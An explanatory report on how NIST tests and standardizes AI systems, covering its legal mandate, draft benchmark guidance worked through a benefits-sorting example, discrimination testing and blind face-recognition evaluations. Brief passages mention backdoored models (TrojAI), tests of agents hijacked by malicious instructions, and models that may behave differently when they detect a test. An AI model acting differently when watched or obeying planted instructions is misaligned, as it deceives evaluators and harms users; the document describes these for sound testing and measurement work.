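# Federal measurement and benchmarking of AI systems: how NIST tests and standards work and why they need periodic revision

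## What NIST does and what its standards can require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. It dates from 1901 and calibrates instruments, sells reference materials of certified composition and keeps official time. It also tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems, publishes advice on how others should test them, and helps write technical standards that companies around the world may choose to follow. This AI work goes out of date quickly. Every leading system may now score nearly full marks on a test that separated strong systems from weak ones two years ago, and advice written for programs that sort photographs does not fully apply to programs that browse the web and send email.

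In testimony to Congress, Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's program on trustworthy AI, said the agency's mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement. The mission does not include policing, and NIST cannot license an AI model, fine its developer or keep it off the market.

### What Congress asked for

NIST's duties on AI come mainly from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. The act's provisions on NIST are in section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. They separate what the agency "shall" do from what its director "may" do, a distinction that matters a good deal for testing.

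NIST must advance frameworks, standards, guidelines and methods for AI. It must support technical standards for trustworthy systems, including standards for detecting bias in training data and applications. It must also take part in standards organizations' work, aiming for AI standards that "reflect the state of technology" and come from open, consensus-based procedures. Congress gave NIST one year to produce guidance on sharing data and on documenting training datasets, and two years to produce a voluntary risk management framework, which it must then "periodically update". The framework, which NIST published in 2023 as the AI Risk Management Framework, may not prescribe particular products. According to NIST's summary, a companion section directs the agency to seek outside experts' views and give the public a chance to comment on its guidelines where appropriate.

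Benchmarks appear only in a list of research that the director may support, which includes "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks for accuracy, transparency, verifiability, and safety assurance". Test datasets are also optional, as are testbeds, which Congress added to the section in 2022 through the CHIPS and Science Act. In its list of mandates, NIST describes that act as directing it to establish testbeds, but the sentence Congress added says "may establish".

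Congress ordered NIST to keep its risk framework current but left testing to its discretion. The section does not require the agency to run a benchmark or replace an outdated one. The closest thing to such a requirement is in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which NIST (2026) quotes in a briefing for its advisory committee. The plan calls on the government to "build, maintain, and update as necessary" AI evaluations related to national security, but it lasts only as long as an administration chooses to follow it.

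The executive branch has shown no wish to make NIST a regulator. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May 2025 that people want a place where someone has checked a model, and that "we're not going to regulate it". A June 2026 executive order also expressly disclaims any authority to make developers obtain a license or clearance before they release a model, according to a law firm's analysis, Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

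A legislature or a buyer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a statute or contract. Federal purchasing is one route, since sellers will find a customer's conditions harder to ignore than NIST's advice. In 2026 NIST announced an agreement between its AI testing center and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies use commercial models.

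### Benchmark, evaluation, guideline, standard

People use the phrase "NIST's AI standards" loosely for four different things, only one of which is a standard in the strict sense.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. NIST built one for what it calls high-level video understanding. It consists of video data and the "ground truth", the answers that the organizers accept as correct. A benchmark produces no measurement until a system attempts the tasks and its answers are scored.

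An evaluation is the whole process of measuring a system. The glossary of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft plan circulated before a workshop that June, describes it as a self-contained set of experiments, together with the task definition, data, metrics, measurement methods, system descriptions, results and analysis. In April 2026, for example, NIST's center for frontier AI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make it work. An evaluation may use many benchmarks, and the same benchmark may be used in hundreds of evaluations. One reason to distinguish the two terms is that two laboratories can give the same model the same questions under different conditions and report different scores.

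A guideline is NIST's own advice. The 2021 glossary defines guides as documents describing "NIST's proposed approach for how to do something". For example, NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations. The agency released it as a draft and took public comments until March 31, 2026. It recommends practices that make results more valid and easier for others to reproduce, but companies are not required to follow them.

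Organizations outside NIST set voluntary consensus standards. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide deck from March 2026, uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. One example is ISO/IEC 4213, which covers performance metrics for classification and similar tasks. SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) formed in 2017, is responsible for that standard and produces most international AI standards. NIST contributes to ISO/IEC 4213 and to more than a dozen other SC 42 projects, including a series on testing AI systems, but it cannot adopt them alone. The slides describe government agencies in the American system as "one set of stakeholders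 among many".

Such a standard may contain requirements. ISO's drafting rules reserve the word "shall" for them, and an organization that claims to conform to ISO/IEC 42001, the committee's best-known AI standard, has to meet every requirement that applies. Making that claim is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't make it has no obligation to follow the standard unless a law or a customer requires it.

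Material can move from one kind of document to another, but not all of it is ready to. After consulting companies and researchers, NIST sorted AI topics by how ready they were for standardization. It put testing methods and metrics in the top group, as urgent and ready, and testing datasets one group lower, among topics that need more scientific work first. In other words, NIST thinks the field can already agree on how to describe and score a test, but not yet on which questions it should include. That ordering seems right to the extent that a good procedure stays useful longer than any particular set of questions.

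A claim that a model "meets NIST standards" because it scored well on a benchmark means very little. The benchmark has no passing score, and a good result is not a certification.

### Measuring without a unit

Much of NIST's authority comes from physical measurement, where "standard" has the older meaning of a reference object or quantity against which people check other things. Since 2019, for example, a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, has defined the kilogram. NIST can put this definition into practice with a Kibble balance, a machine that weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. NIST calibrates reference masses for other laboratories, which check the weights that inspectors use to test grocers' scales. Each step in this chain has a known uncertainty. If two scales disagree, someone can trace the chain back and find out which is wrong.

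"Reasoning ability" has no unit and no chain of calibrations linking it to a reference standard. If one model does better on competition mathematics and another on legal puzzles, no standard exists to settle which of them reasons better. An evaluator has to decide what counts as reasoning, largely by choosing the questions. Testing specialists call the property a test is meant to measure its construct. An AI test partly creates its construct, whereas a grocer's scale has no influence on what a kilogram is.

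The scoring rule involves the same kind of choice, and a small example in text retrieval makes it visible. Say that 100 documents in a collection answer a query. System A returns 180 documents, 90 of which are relevant. System B returns 50, all relevant. Precision (P) is the share of returned documents that are relevant: 0.50 for A and 1.00 for B. Recall (R) is the share of relevant documents that the system found: 0.90 for A and 0.50 for B. The F-measure, one of the accuracy measures that the 2021 plan lists, combines the two:

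F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The evaluator chooses β, which sets how much recall counts relative to precision. The same two systems rank differently depending on that choice, with B ahead 0.67 to 0.64 when β = 1 and A ahead 0.78 to 0.56 when β = 2. A lawyer who must find every relevant document in a case wants β = 2, and someone looking for a few good articles might prefer β = 1.

The results are still not arbitrary, because once everyone has agreed on the documents, the relevance judgments and the value of β, anyone can repeat the calculation, and a laboratory can get it wrong. The agreement serves as a common reference, as the unit does for mass, and it needs renewing when circumstances change.

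NIST said something close to this about the whole field in 2021. Its planning team wrote that it did not believe a single meaningful evaluation, metric or method could measure "all of AI as we currently know it". The reasons were practical: AI has many applications, each may operate in many settings, and people may care about several properties of the same system. The team added that even with great labor NIST could not cover every application and setting one by one. It would do basic research on measurement and build tests where the need was greatest. (It ruled the speed of AI chips out of scope, which removed one of the few quantities in the area that has an ordinary physical unit.)

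The position was a planning judgment that the team supported with a few sentences of reasoning and no experiment, but it has held up well. If anything, the difficulty has grown, because no evaluator can list everything that users will ask of a model that both writes software and answers medical questions. The plan's glossary still defined an AI system as something that one can apply "to a specific AI task", which describes a fingerprint matcher but not a model like that.

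### From fingerprints to language models

NIST's tests of AI began in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification. By 2021 the agency counted hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. For most of that time it measured how accurate a system was and how much noise or unfamiliar data reduced that accuracy. Fingerprints suited this approach because two prints either come from the same finger or do not, so a tester who knows where the prints came from can count the system's errors.

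NIST later added speech tests, which measured whether a program could recognize a speaker or identify a language. The text retrieval tests it has run since 1992 have less definite answers, because a person has to judge whether a document is relevant to a query. Tests of video, handwriting, translation and robotics followed. NIST has also long tested vendors' face recognition algorithms, and there the identity of the person in the picture is again a definite answer. In 2019 it went beyond overall accuracy and published measurements of how error rates in face recognition differed between demographic groups.

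The 2021 plan went much further. It listed explainability, privacy, security, safety and the reduction of bias among the properties that NIST meant to define and measure. It acknowledged that bias is hard to measure, partly because people use the word to mean many different things, and that safety has the same problem. For security, NIST was already running a competition called TrojAI, in which research teams tried to detect AI models that had been secretly trained to misbehave. NIST scored their detectors on data that the teams could not see.

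With language models, NIST's tests have expanded from what a system outputs to what it does and how it affects people. NIST's GenAI program tests programs that generate content against programs that try to detect it. In January 2025, the agency's frontier AI center described tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The center had built an imitation office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and checked whether malicious instructions could hijack an agent working in it. In late 2026, the center released a draft on measuring "uplift", the difference that AI makes to what people can do. Unlike a fingerprint test, which needs a set of prints and an answer key, an uplift study needs human participants and a comparison group working without the AI.

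### Who does what now

Two parts of NIST do most of its AI work. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), one of the agency's permanent laboratories, develops ways to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy. It runs the GenAI and Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programs and coordinates the federal government's part in AI standards. NIST's term for checking AI systems is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

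NIST's center for frontier AI handles the most capable models. Its duties, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists them, include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for possible hidden backdoors. The center also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments, though this duty has little to do with measurement.

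The center's work overlaps with ITL's. The center writes guidelines on evaluation as well as running evaluations, and ITL tests systems as well as working on standards. Both worked on agents in 2026. But generally, the center is the better source on whether a new frontier model can help an attacker, and ITL is the better source on how an international standard defines a metric.

The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. According to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025, that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

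The latest name follows from the White House's September 29, 2026, executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order did not change the legal definition of AI (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). In early December, some agencies were still using the old term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

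Outside organizations take part through the NIST AI Consortium. NIST announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and it brought together more than 280 organizations. On May 29, 2026 NIST renamed it, invited new members and divided its work among six task groups:

- a group drafting text on TEVV, which NIST will submit to standards organizations as a "zero draft", a preliminary version that is as complete as possible
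- a group on annotation, building tools to assess risks and impacts for the ARIA program
- a group on gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation
- a group working with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on the failings of language models, such as false information and leaks of sensitive data
- a group on templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests
- a group on chemical and biological security, which NIST is restarting from the consortium's earlier period

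FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats the change as part of a wider shift in approach under President Trump, and the stated aims now lean toward innovation and adoption. The chemical and biological group shows that some of the older concerns remain. The reorganization also delayed work, and in late July NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026.

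Only organizations can join NIST's AI consortium, and members sign a research agreement with the agency. According to the *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe the arrangement publicly only with a fixed statement. That statement includes a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service used in it, so a developer cannot present its membership as a test result.

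## How a benchmark evaluation is designed and run

NIST's most detailed advice on testing language models is the draft guideline AI 800-2, "Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models", which the agency's frontier AI center released on January 30, 2026. It covers tests that a program can score without a person judging every answer. According to the center's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, such tests cannot meet every objective but can help organizations short of time, expertise or money. They work best on structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time (Smith, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, 2026), and less well where quality is subjective or a person takes part in the task.

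The draft groups nine practices into three stages. Evaluators first decide what to measure and choose benchmarks (practices 1.1 and 1.2), then set up and run the test (2.1 to 2.4), and finally analyze and report the results (3.1 to 3.3).

The January text is a first version, and both its content and its number may change. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, still cited it in *Best Practice* in July 2026. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI was formerly numbered AI 100-2, but NIST released a new draft in November 2026, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) gives its number as Special Publication 2400-102. The center said in January that guidelines for other kinds of evaluation would follow, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced one in November.

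To see how these practices fit together, suppose an agency pays a heating subsidy, and its clerks sort each application into one of four queues: ready for a decision, missing documents, urgent because the household is about to lose its heating, or meant for another program. The agency wants to know whether a language model could do the sorting. Real agencies will face such questions. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that the AI Action Plan calls for guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves.

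### Choosing the question and the test items

Under practice 1.1, evaluators write down how they will use the result and which ability they want to measure. "Can the model sort applications?" is too vague on both counts. The agency will use the result to decide whether to start a pilot in which the model proposes a queue and a clerk confirms it. It defines the ability as choosing the queue that two experienced caseworkers would agree on for a typed application in English. The test excludes handwritten applications, Spanish applications, and the decision about who gets the money.

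The agency also decides to score urgent applications separately. The draft notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on worst-case behavior, according to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by Princeton University researchers. The worst case here is a household that loses its heating while its application waits in the wrong queue. If one application in ten is urgent, a program that never used the urgent queue could still score 90% overall, and an agency that skipped practice 1.1 might well buy it.

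In Practice 1.2, evaluators choose benchmarks. They record what each candidate measures and whether that is the ability they care about or only a proxy for it. Say the agency finds two. The first has 3,000 multiple-choice questions on benefits law, and many developers have published their scores on it. The second has 1,205 old applications to another state's heating program, with the names changed, each labeled with the queue that two caseworkers chose. The first is only a proxy for sorting applications, because a model could know the law well and still miss a disconnection notice on the last page of an attachment. The agency picks the second, even though the other state's forms differ somewhat from its own.

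Before committing to the test, the agency reads a sample of the items. It checks that there are enough items and that they aren't so easy or so hard that every model would get about the same score. It also notes that the other state published the answers, so they may have been in a model's training data.

The International Network warns that evaluators who automate scoring tend to drift toward testing whatever a machine can score easily. For example, it is easier to check a queue label than to check whether the model would notice that an applicant is confused and needs a phone call, though noticing this may matter more for some applicants.

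### Settings that change the score

Practice 2.1 covers the evaluation protocol, which is the set of procedures evaluators use to give a model test items and score its responses. According to the Princeton comment, the draft's design principles are comparability between models, resemblance to real use, cost control and performance optimization. These principles conflict with each other. Giving every model an identical prompt makes the comparison cleaner, but one model may do badly only because the wording doesn't suit it. The International Network's sensible compromise is to always score answers in the same way, but let the purpose of the test determine how far to standardize the way models produce them.

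**Prompt format.** The agency writes a prompt that explains the four queues and asks for one label and a one-sentence reason. It expects to revise the wording a few times. If it tested those revisions on the same applications used for the final score, the wording would fit those applications too closely and the score would be too high. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests looking closely at two to five items, tuning the prompt on 70–80% of the full set, and saving the other 20–30% for the final test.

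With 1,205 applications, that split would leave at most about 360 for the final test, and only about 36 of those would be urgent. But the network also says that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage. So the agency explores with 5 applications, tunes on 200 and holds back 1,000 for the final test, including 100 urgent ones.

Clerks can look things up in the program handbook, so the agency gives the model a tool to search it. The agency doesn't give the model internet access, because the answers are online. According to Smith, NIST treats internet access as an especially important setting for this reason.

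**Budgets.** The search tool makes the model an agent, so the test needs to limit the resources it can use. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that the draft covers budgets of tokens (the fragments of text in which developers measure a model's input and output), time and money, as well as conditions for stopping and the "scaffolding", the software that connects the model to its tools. The agency allows five searches and 8,000 tokens per application, and if the model runs out before answering, the application counts as missorted. A much smaller budget could make a capable model look weak, while a much larger one could produce a score that the agency could never afford to reproduce across all its mail.

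NIST records the model's reasoning effort, a setting for how much it works through a problem before answering. More effort generally raises both the score and the cost of the evaluation. NIST also records which company serves the model, since some providers use the same name for compressed versions that perform differently.

**Number of trials.** Models can give different answers to the same input, even at settings meant to remove randomness, so the agency runs each application three times. It then has to decide how to combine the three results, and the choice changes what the score means. If the model sorts a certain application correctly with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then the expected scores are:

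- average of the three tries: p
- majority of the three: 3p²(1 − p) + p³
- at least one correct: 1 − (1 − p)³

For p = 0.7 these come to 70%, 78% and 97%. The last method, which researchers call pass@3, makes sense when someone can easily check three answers and keep a good one, as with computer code that can be checked by running it. In the pilot the model would sort each application once, so the agency uses the average.

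**The automated grader.** A short program can compare the model's queue with the caseworkers' queue, but it can't assess the quality of the model's one-sentence reason. The agency uses a second language model to judge the reasons against written criteria, and has clerks grade a random sample of them to measure the judge's error. The judge passes 91% of all the reasons. In a sample of 100, it passes 90 and the clerks pass 84, so its pass rate is about six points too high and a better estimate for the whole set is 85%. This correction is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a technique the International Network recommends.

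### Code, runs and debugging

Practice 2.2 covers the code that runs the protocol. The International Network, which refers readers to AI 800-2 for more detail, asks for numbered versions, separate components that evaluators can swap, and documentation of known limits. The agency calls its first version 1.0.0. A bug fix would make it 1.0.1, and a new definition of "urgent" would make it 2.0.0, because scores from before and after that change would measure different things. Without version numbers, readers could compare those scores without realizing that the definition had changed.

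Practice 2.3 covers running the test and tracking results. The agency starts with small runs to catch problems before it pays for a large one. It saves the complete logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, the provider and every setting, and it labels each run as debugging or final. An agency that keeps only the average score can't investigate when the score looks odd, and it may mix a debugging run into its final results without noticing.

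Practice 2.4 is debugging. In the agency's first small run, the model gets 99% right, which is suspiciously high, so a staff member reads the transcripts. She finds that the other state gave its attachments names like "urgent_0412.pdf", and the model was reading the answer off the file name. After the agency renames the files, the score falls to 92%. Part of that drop is a scoring error, because the scoring program rejects "Urgent." for its period. The model also refuses to process a few applications that mention violence at home. It would refuse them in the pilot too, so the agency counts the refusals as errors instead of treating them as a bug in the test, and says so in its report.

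Mistakes like these occur in well-known benchmarks. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, counted empty responses as successes, and that SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, had too few checks on the repairs. They concluded that such faults can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. An error of that size would exceed most of the differences between models that buyers care about, so debugging may well improve accuracy more per hour of work than any other practice.

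A harder problem to fix is that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and an applicant called "Test Person 14" would be a strong hint. The International Network tells evaluators to report any case where a model remarks that it is being tested. It also acknowledges that the absence of such a remark doesn't show that the model is unaware of the test, and that how to measure unstated awareness is still an open research question.

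### What the agency may claim

In the final run, the model puts 94% of all applications and 82% of urgent ones in the right queue, averaged over the three trials. Practice 3.1 calls for statistical analysis to put a margin of uncertainty around each figure. The margin is about five times as wide for urgent applications because there are only 100 of them. The Princeton comment quotes the draft's caution that this calculation may leave out the effects of things like prompt format. Without the margins, an agency might choose this model over a rival that scored 93%, even though a second test could easily reverse the order.

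Practice 3.2 covers sharing details and data. NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The agency publishes its prompt, settings, code version and item-level results, so if another office gets 88% with the same model, the two can work out why. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) calls good reporting a prerequisite for informed decisions and meaningful oversight.

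Practice 3.3 tells evaluators to qualify their claims. On these results, the agency could write:

> With a handbook search tool and the published prompt, this version of the model chose the same queue as the caseworkers in 94% of trials on 1,000 typed English applications to another state's heating program. It recognized 82% of urgent applications.

Every qualification comes from an earlier decision. "Typed English" comes from the objective, "another state's" from the choice of benchmark, and "in 94% of trials" from the rule for combining the tries. The agency can't claim that the model "can process benefit applications", because it never tested eligibility decisions. It also can't claim 94% accuracy on its own forms. The agency set out to learn whether the model could sort the mail without a clerk checking, and it can reasonably say that a model that misses nearly one urgent case in five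 should not.

The claim can also go out of date, because the provider may update the model next month. The Box Commons found nothing in the draft on how often to repeat a test or what should trigger a repeat, a surprising gap given how often these systems change. The Princeton researchers objected that the draft treats a model's consistency from one run to the next as secondary to its accuracy.

### What ten governments agreed on

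The International Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on and questions that remained open. They completed the best-practice document around the time of a July meeting in Seoul, and Britain's AI Security Institute describes it as their first (UK AISI, 2026).

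It is written for outside evaluators who run existing tests on other organizations' models. It follows the first two stages of AI 800-2 almost step by step, from objectives through debugging, and borrows three of NIST's design principles. On some points it is more concrete than AI 800-2, or at least more prescriptive. For example, it gives percentages for splitting the data.

The network's document has no counterpart to NIST's third stage. Interpreting results is outside its scope, and its advice to report uncertainty appears, oddly, in a list of common debugging problems. It also leaves out tests of agents and refers readers to AI 800-2 and work by independent researchers instead. An outside evaluator who followed only this document would therefore know how to produce the agency's 94% but would have little help in deciding what to say about it. Individual members have tried to fill that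 gap with blog posts, such as the Canadian one.

The overlap between the two documents is weak evidence that NIST's advice is right. The United States belongs to the network, its center hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the center's own efforts. The agreement is still useful, since a developer that sells in several countries may not have to explain its test results differently to each government. The members also left some questions open. The most important one for a small evaluator may be whether a cheaper, cut-down version of an evaluation still counts as good practice.

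### Testing for discrimination

A coalition of 18 civil rights and consumer groups thought NIST had paid too little attention to the first step. Their submission, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), draws on the alliance's trial of the draft. The alliance, which fights housing discrimination, followed NIST's guidance to test whether language models steered homebuyers by race when recommending houses. It concluded that the most important decisions came in the first step, because a well-run evaluation can miss serious harm if nobody set out to look for it.

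The coalition asked NIST to amend practice 1.1 so that evaluators would test AI in high-stakes fields for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means a system responds differently to identical inputs from people in different protected groups. Disparate impact means outcomes are worse for one group even if nobody treats its members differently on purpose. Under practice 1.2, evaluators would have to record whether a benchmark could detect such differences. The coalition also wanted monitoring after deployment, advice on what to do when a test reveals harm, and public money for new benchmarks in housing, lending, criminal justice, child welfare, education, healthcare and employment.

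The heating agency could do some of this with its existing tools. To look for disparate treatment, it could copy each application, change only the applicant's name and count how often the queue changes. Disparate impact is harder to measure. If 20 of the 100 urgent applications come from one ethnic group, every missed case moves that group's score by five points, so the agency would need many more applications to measure the impact reliably.

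The draft's stated scope answers part of the letter. The draft focuses on capabilities, but NIST adds that many of the practices also apply to other aspects of a model's behavior, and that wording doesn't exclude discrimination. The coalition could also cite the draft's interest in worst-case behavior. Its request for human review and field tests alongside automated benchmarks is consistent with NIST's statement that benchmarks can't do everything. The alliance asked for them because staff who checked the raw data from its housing test by hand found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

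Still, permission to test for discrimination falls well short of what the coalition wanted. An evaluator can follow all nine practices without ever comparing two groups. Monitoring, remedies and funding for new benchmarks are outside the scope of a guide to benchmark tests. NIST could recommend discrimination tests in the final version, but that is politically unlikely. In the AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework, and a new section on disparate impact would conflict with that instruction.

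### Building an assessment from scratch

Some of what the coalition asked for fits better in another NIST draft, AI 200-2, which the agency released for comment in August 2026. It describes how organizations can design their own assessments of AI systems. The draft calls such an assessment a "TEVV-Athlon", which, like a decathlon, tests a competitor on several events. According to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a TEVV-Athlon consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the things the organization wants to measure.

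The work has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The heating agency would begin with its own goals: faster sorting, fewer urgent cases that go astray and no extra trouble for applicants. In the second stage it would turn these into things it can measure and choose ways to measure them. Its plan might look like this:

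| Event | Tool | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run on 1,000 old applications | Scoring program | Sorting accuracy |
| Staff write confusing or misleading applications | Log of wrong queues | Performance on unusual input |
| Six-week trial with clerks | Record of the wrong proposals that clerks correct | Human checking |
| The same six-week trial | Short survey of applicants | Effect on applicants |

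The third stage is carrying out the plan. In the fourth, the agency combines the results and assesses how far they support a decision.

The benchmark from AI 800-2 now fills one row of the table, and the other rows can change what its result means. The model missed 18 of the 100 urgent applications. If clerks catch half of those, nine of the 100 urgent households still end up in the wrong queue. If the clerks come to trust the model and catch only a third, twelve do. The agency couldn't learn which to expect by testing the model on more old applications, because the answer depends on how its clerks behave when they are busy.

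An agency that builds its own assessment instead of using an existing benchmark needs staff who can design a trial and six weeks to run it. It also loses the chance to notice its own mistakes by comparing its scores with other organizations'. A sensible agency would probably run the benchmark first, since that costs little and can rule out a bad model within days, and pay for the trial only if the model does well.

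NIST also warns in its draft about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure often stops being a good one when people make it their target. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, applies this warning to the framework and expects companies to come under pressure to turn it into another checklist. The framework is also flexible enough that the organization choosing the Events, which is often the one that wants to use the system, can choose easy ones.

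## Blind tests that the government runs itself

In some of its evaluations, NIST chooses the test questions itself and keeps them secret from all participants. This stops developers from picking easy tests or training their systems on the questions. NIST calls such data "sequestered" or "blind".

NIST's instructions for its fingerprint search test show how this usually works. NIST publishes a test plan and an application programming interface (API), which specifies the commands that every entry must accept. A developer asks for a small validation dataset, wraps its algorithm in the interface and builds it as a software library. It runs the library on the validation data and sends NIST the encrypted output with a signed agreement. NIST uses the output to check that the software behaves the same way on its own computers, then runs the library on the hidden data and publishes the scores.

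Developers enter the face recognition test by sending NIST compiled code, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes running the algorithms as "black boxes", meaning that NIST doesn't learn how they work. Developers don't see the test photos, which include millions of police mugshots that NIST couldn't easily share.

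Sending the data to the developers is cheaper but gives weaker protection. For a test of software that spots activities in surveillance video, such as a person opening a car trunk, NIST (2019) invited developers to submit programs that it would run on sequestered footage with its own hardware. In another version, described in NIST (2024), developers ran their systems on their own machines and uploaded the output. The test videos had been the same since 2022. A team that has the videos can watch them and tune its system to fit, which the rules forbid but nothing else prevents.

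### Scoring a face matcher

NIST's best-known blind test is the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). In 2023, NIST split the test into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers tasks such as judging photo quality.

The simplest task is verification, also written 1:1, in which software decides whether two photos show the same person. A passport gate does this. The software turns each photo into a template, a set of numbers describing the face, and compares the two templates to get a similarity score. Whoever operates the system picks a threshold T and accepts any pair that scores T or higher. That leaves two possible errors:

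FMR(T) = different-person pairs scoring T or higher ÷ all different-person pairs

FNMR(T) = same-person pairs scoring below T ÷ all same-person pairs

A passport gate with a high false match rate (FMR) lets through people using someone else's passport, while one with a high false non-match rate (FNMR) turns away the passport's owner.

Suppose an algorithm gives ten same-person pairs the scores 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.42. It gives ten different-person pairs 0.71, 0.55, 0.48, 0.39, 0.33, 0.30, 0.24, 0.19, 0.12 and 0.08. The error rates depend on where the operator puts the threshold:

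| Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 30% |

At a high enough threshold, the false match rate falls to zero and the false non-match rate rises to one (NIST, 2019). A vendor could therefore advertise a low rate for either error by ignoring the other. NIST avoids this problem by setting each algorithm's threshold to produce the same false match rate and then comparing false non-match rates. The default in the 1:1 test is one false match per million comparisons, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. In March 2026 the test covered more than 350 algorithms, and one ranked just above the middle wrongly rejected 1.08% of same-person pairs of border photos at that setting.

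Measuring such a rare error takes fewer photos than one might expect, because NIST can compare each photo with every other. Photos of 10,000 different people make 49,995,000 pairs, which should produce about 50 false matches at a rate of one in a million. (The pairs aren't independent, since each face appears in 9,999 of them, so the estimate is less certain than a count of 50 would normally imply.)

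### Searching millions of faces

Police usually have a different problem. They have one photo and want to know whether anyone in a database matches it. Such a search, written 1:N, compares the photo with all N people enrolled, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that a search for someone who isn't in the database would return at least one wrong person would be:

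1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With a false match rate of one in a million, the chance that a search returns at least one false match is about 80% for a database of 1.6 million people and nearly 100% for 12 million. To limit false matches to one per 1,000 searches of 12 million people, an operator would need a rate of about one in 12 billion.

NIST measures searches in two ways. A detective with one photo can look through a list of candidates, so NIST counts how often the right person is missing from the top of the list. A licensing office that checks tens of thousands of applicants a day can't review a list for each one, so NIST limits how many searches may produce a false alarm and counts how often the software misses someone who is in the database.

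In April 2014 NIST reported on algorithms that developers had submitted the previous October. Grother and colleagues repeated exactly the same test in 2018, with 1.6 million people enrolled:

| Error | Best algorithm, October 2013 | Best algorithm, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not first on the list | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person not in the first 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Right person missed, with false alarms in 1 search per 1,000 | 9.7% | 1.6% |

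Developers had replaced their older methods with deep convolutional neural networks, a kind of AI model suited to images. By June 2018, at least 28 developers had beaten the best 2013 algorithm. Few claims of AI progress from those years rest on such a clean comparison. The test was the same and the photos were hidden from developers, so better software is by far the most likely explanation for the gain.

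In the tests with 12 million people, which algorithm was better depended on the intended use. One of Microsoft's algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45% of searches, which would have made it the better choice for a detective. When NIST allowed false alarms in just one search per 1,000, the same algorithm missed the right person in 15.8% of searches and one from a developer called SIAT missed 10.7%, so a licensing office would have been better served by SIAT's.

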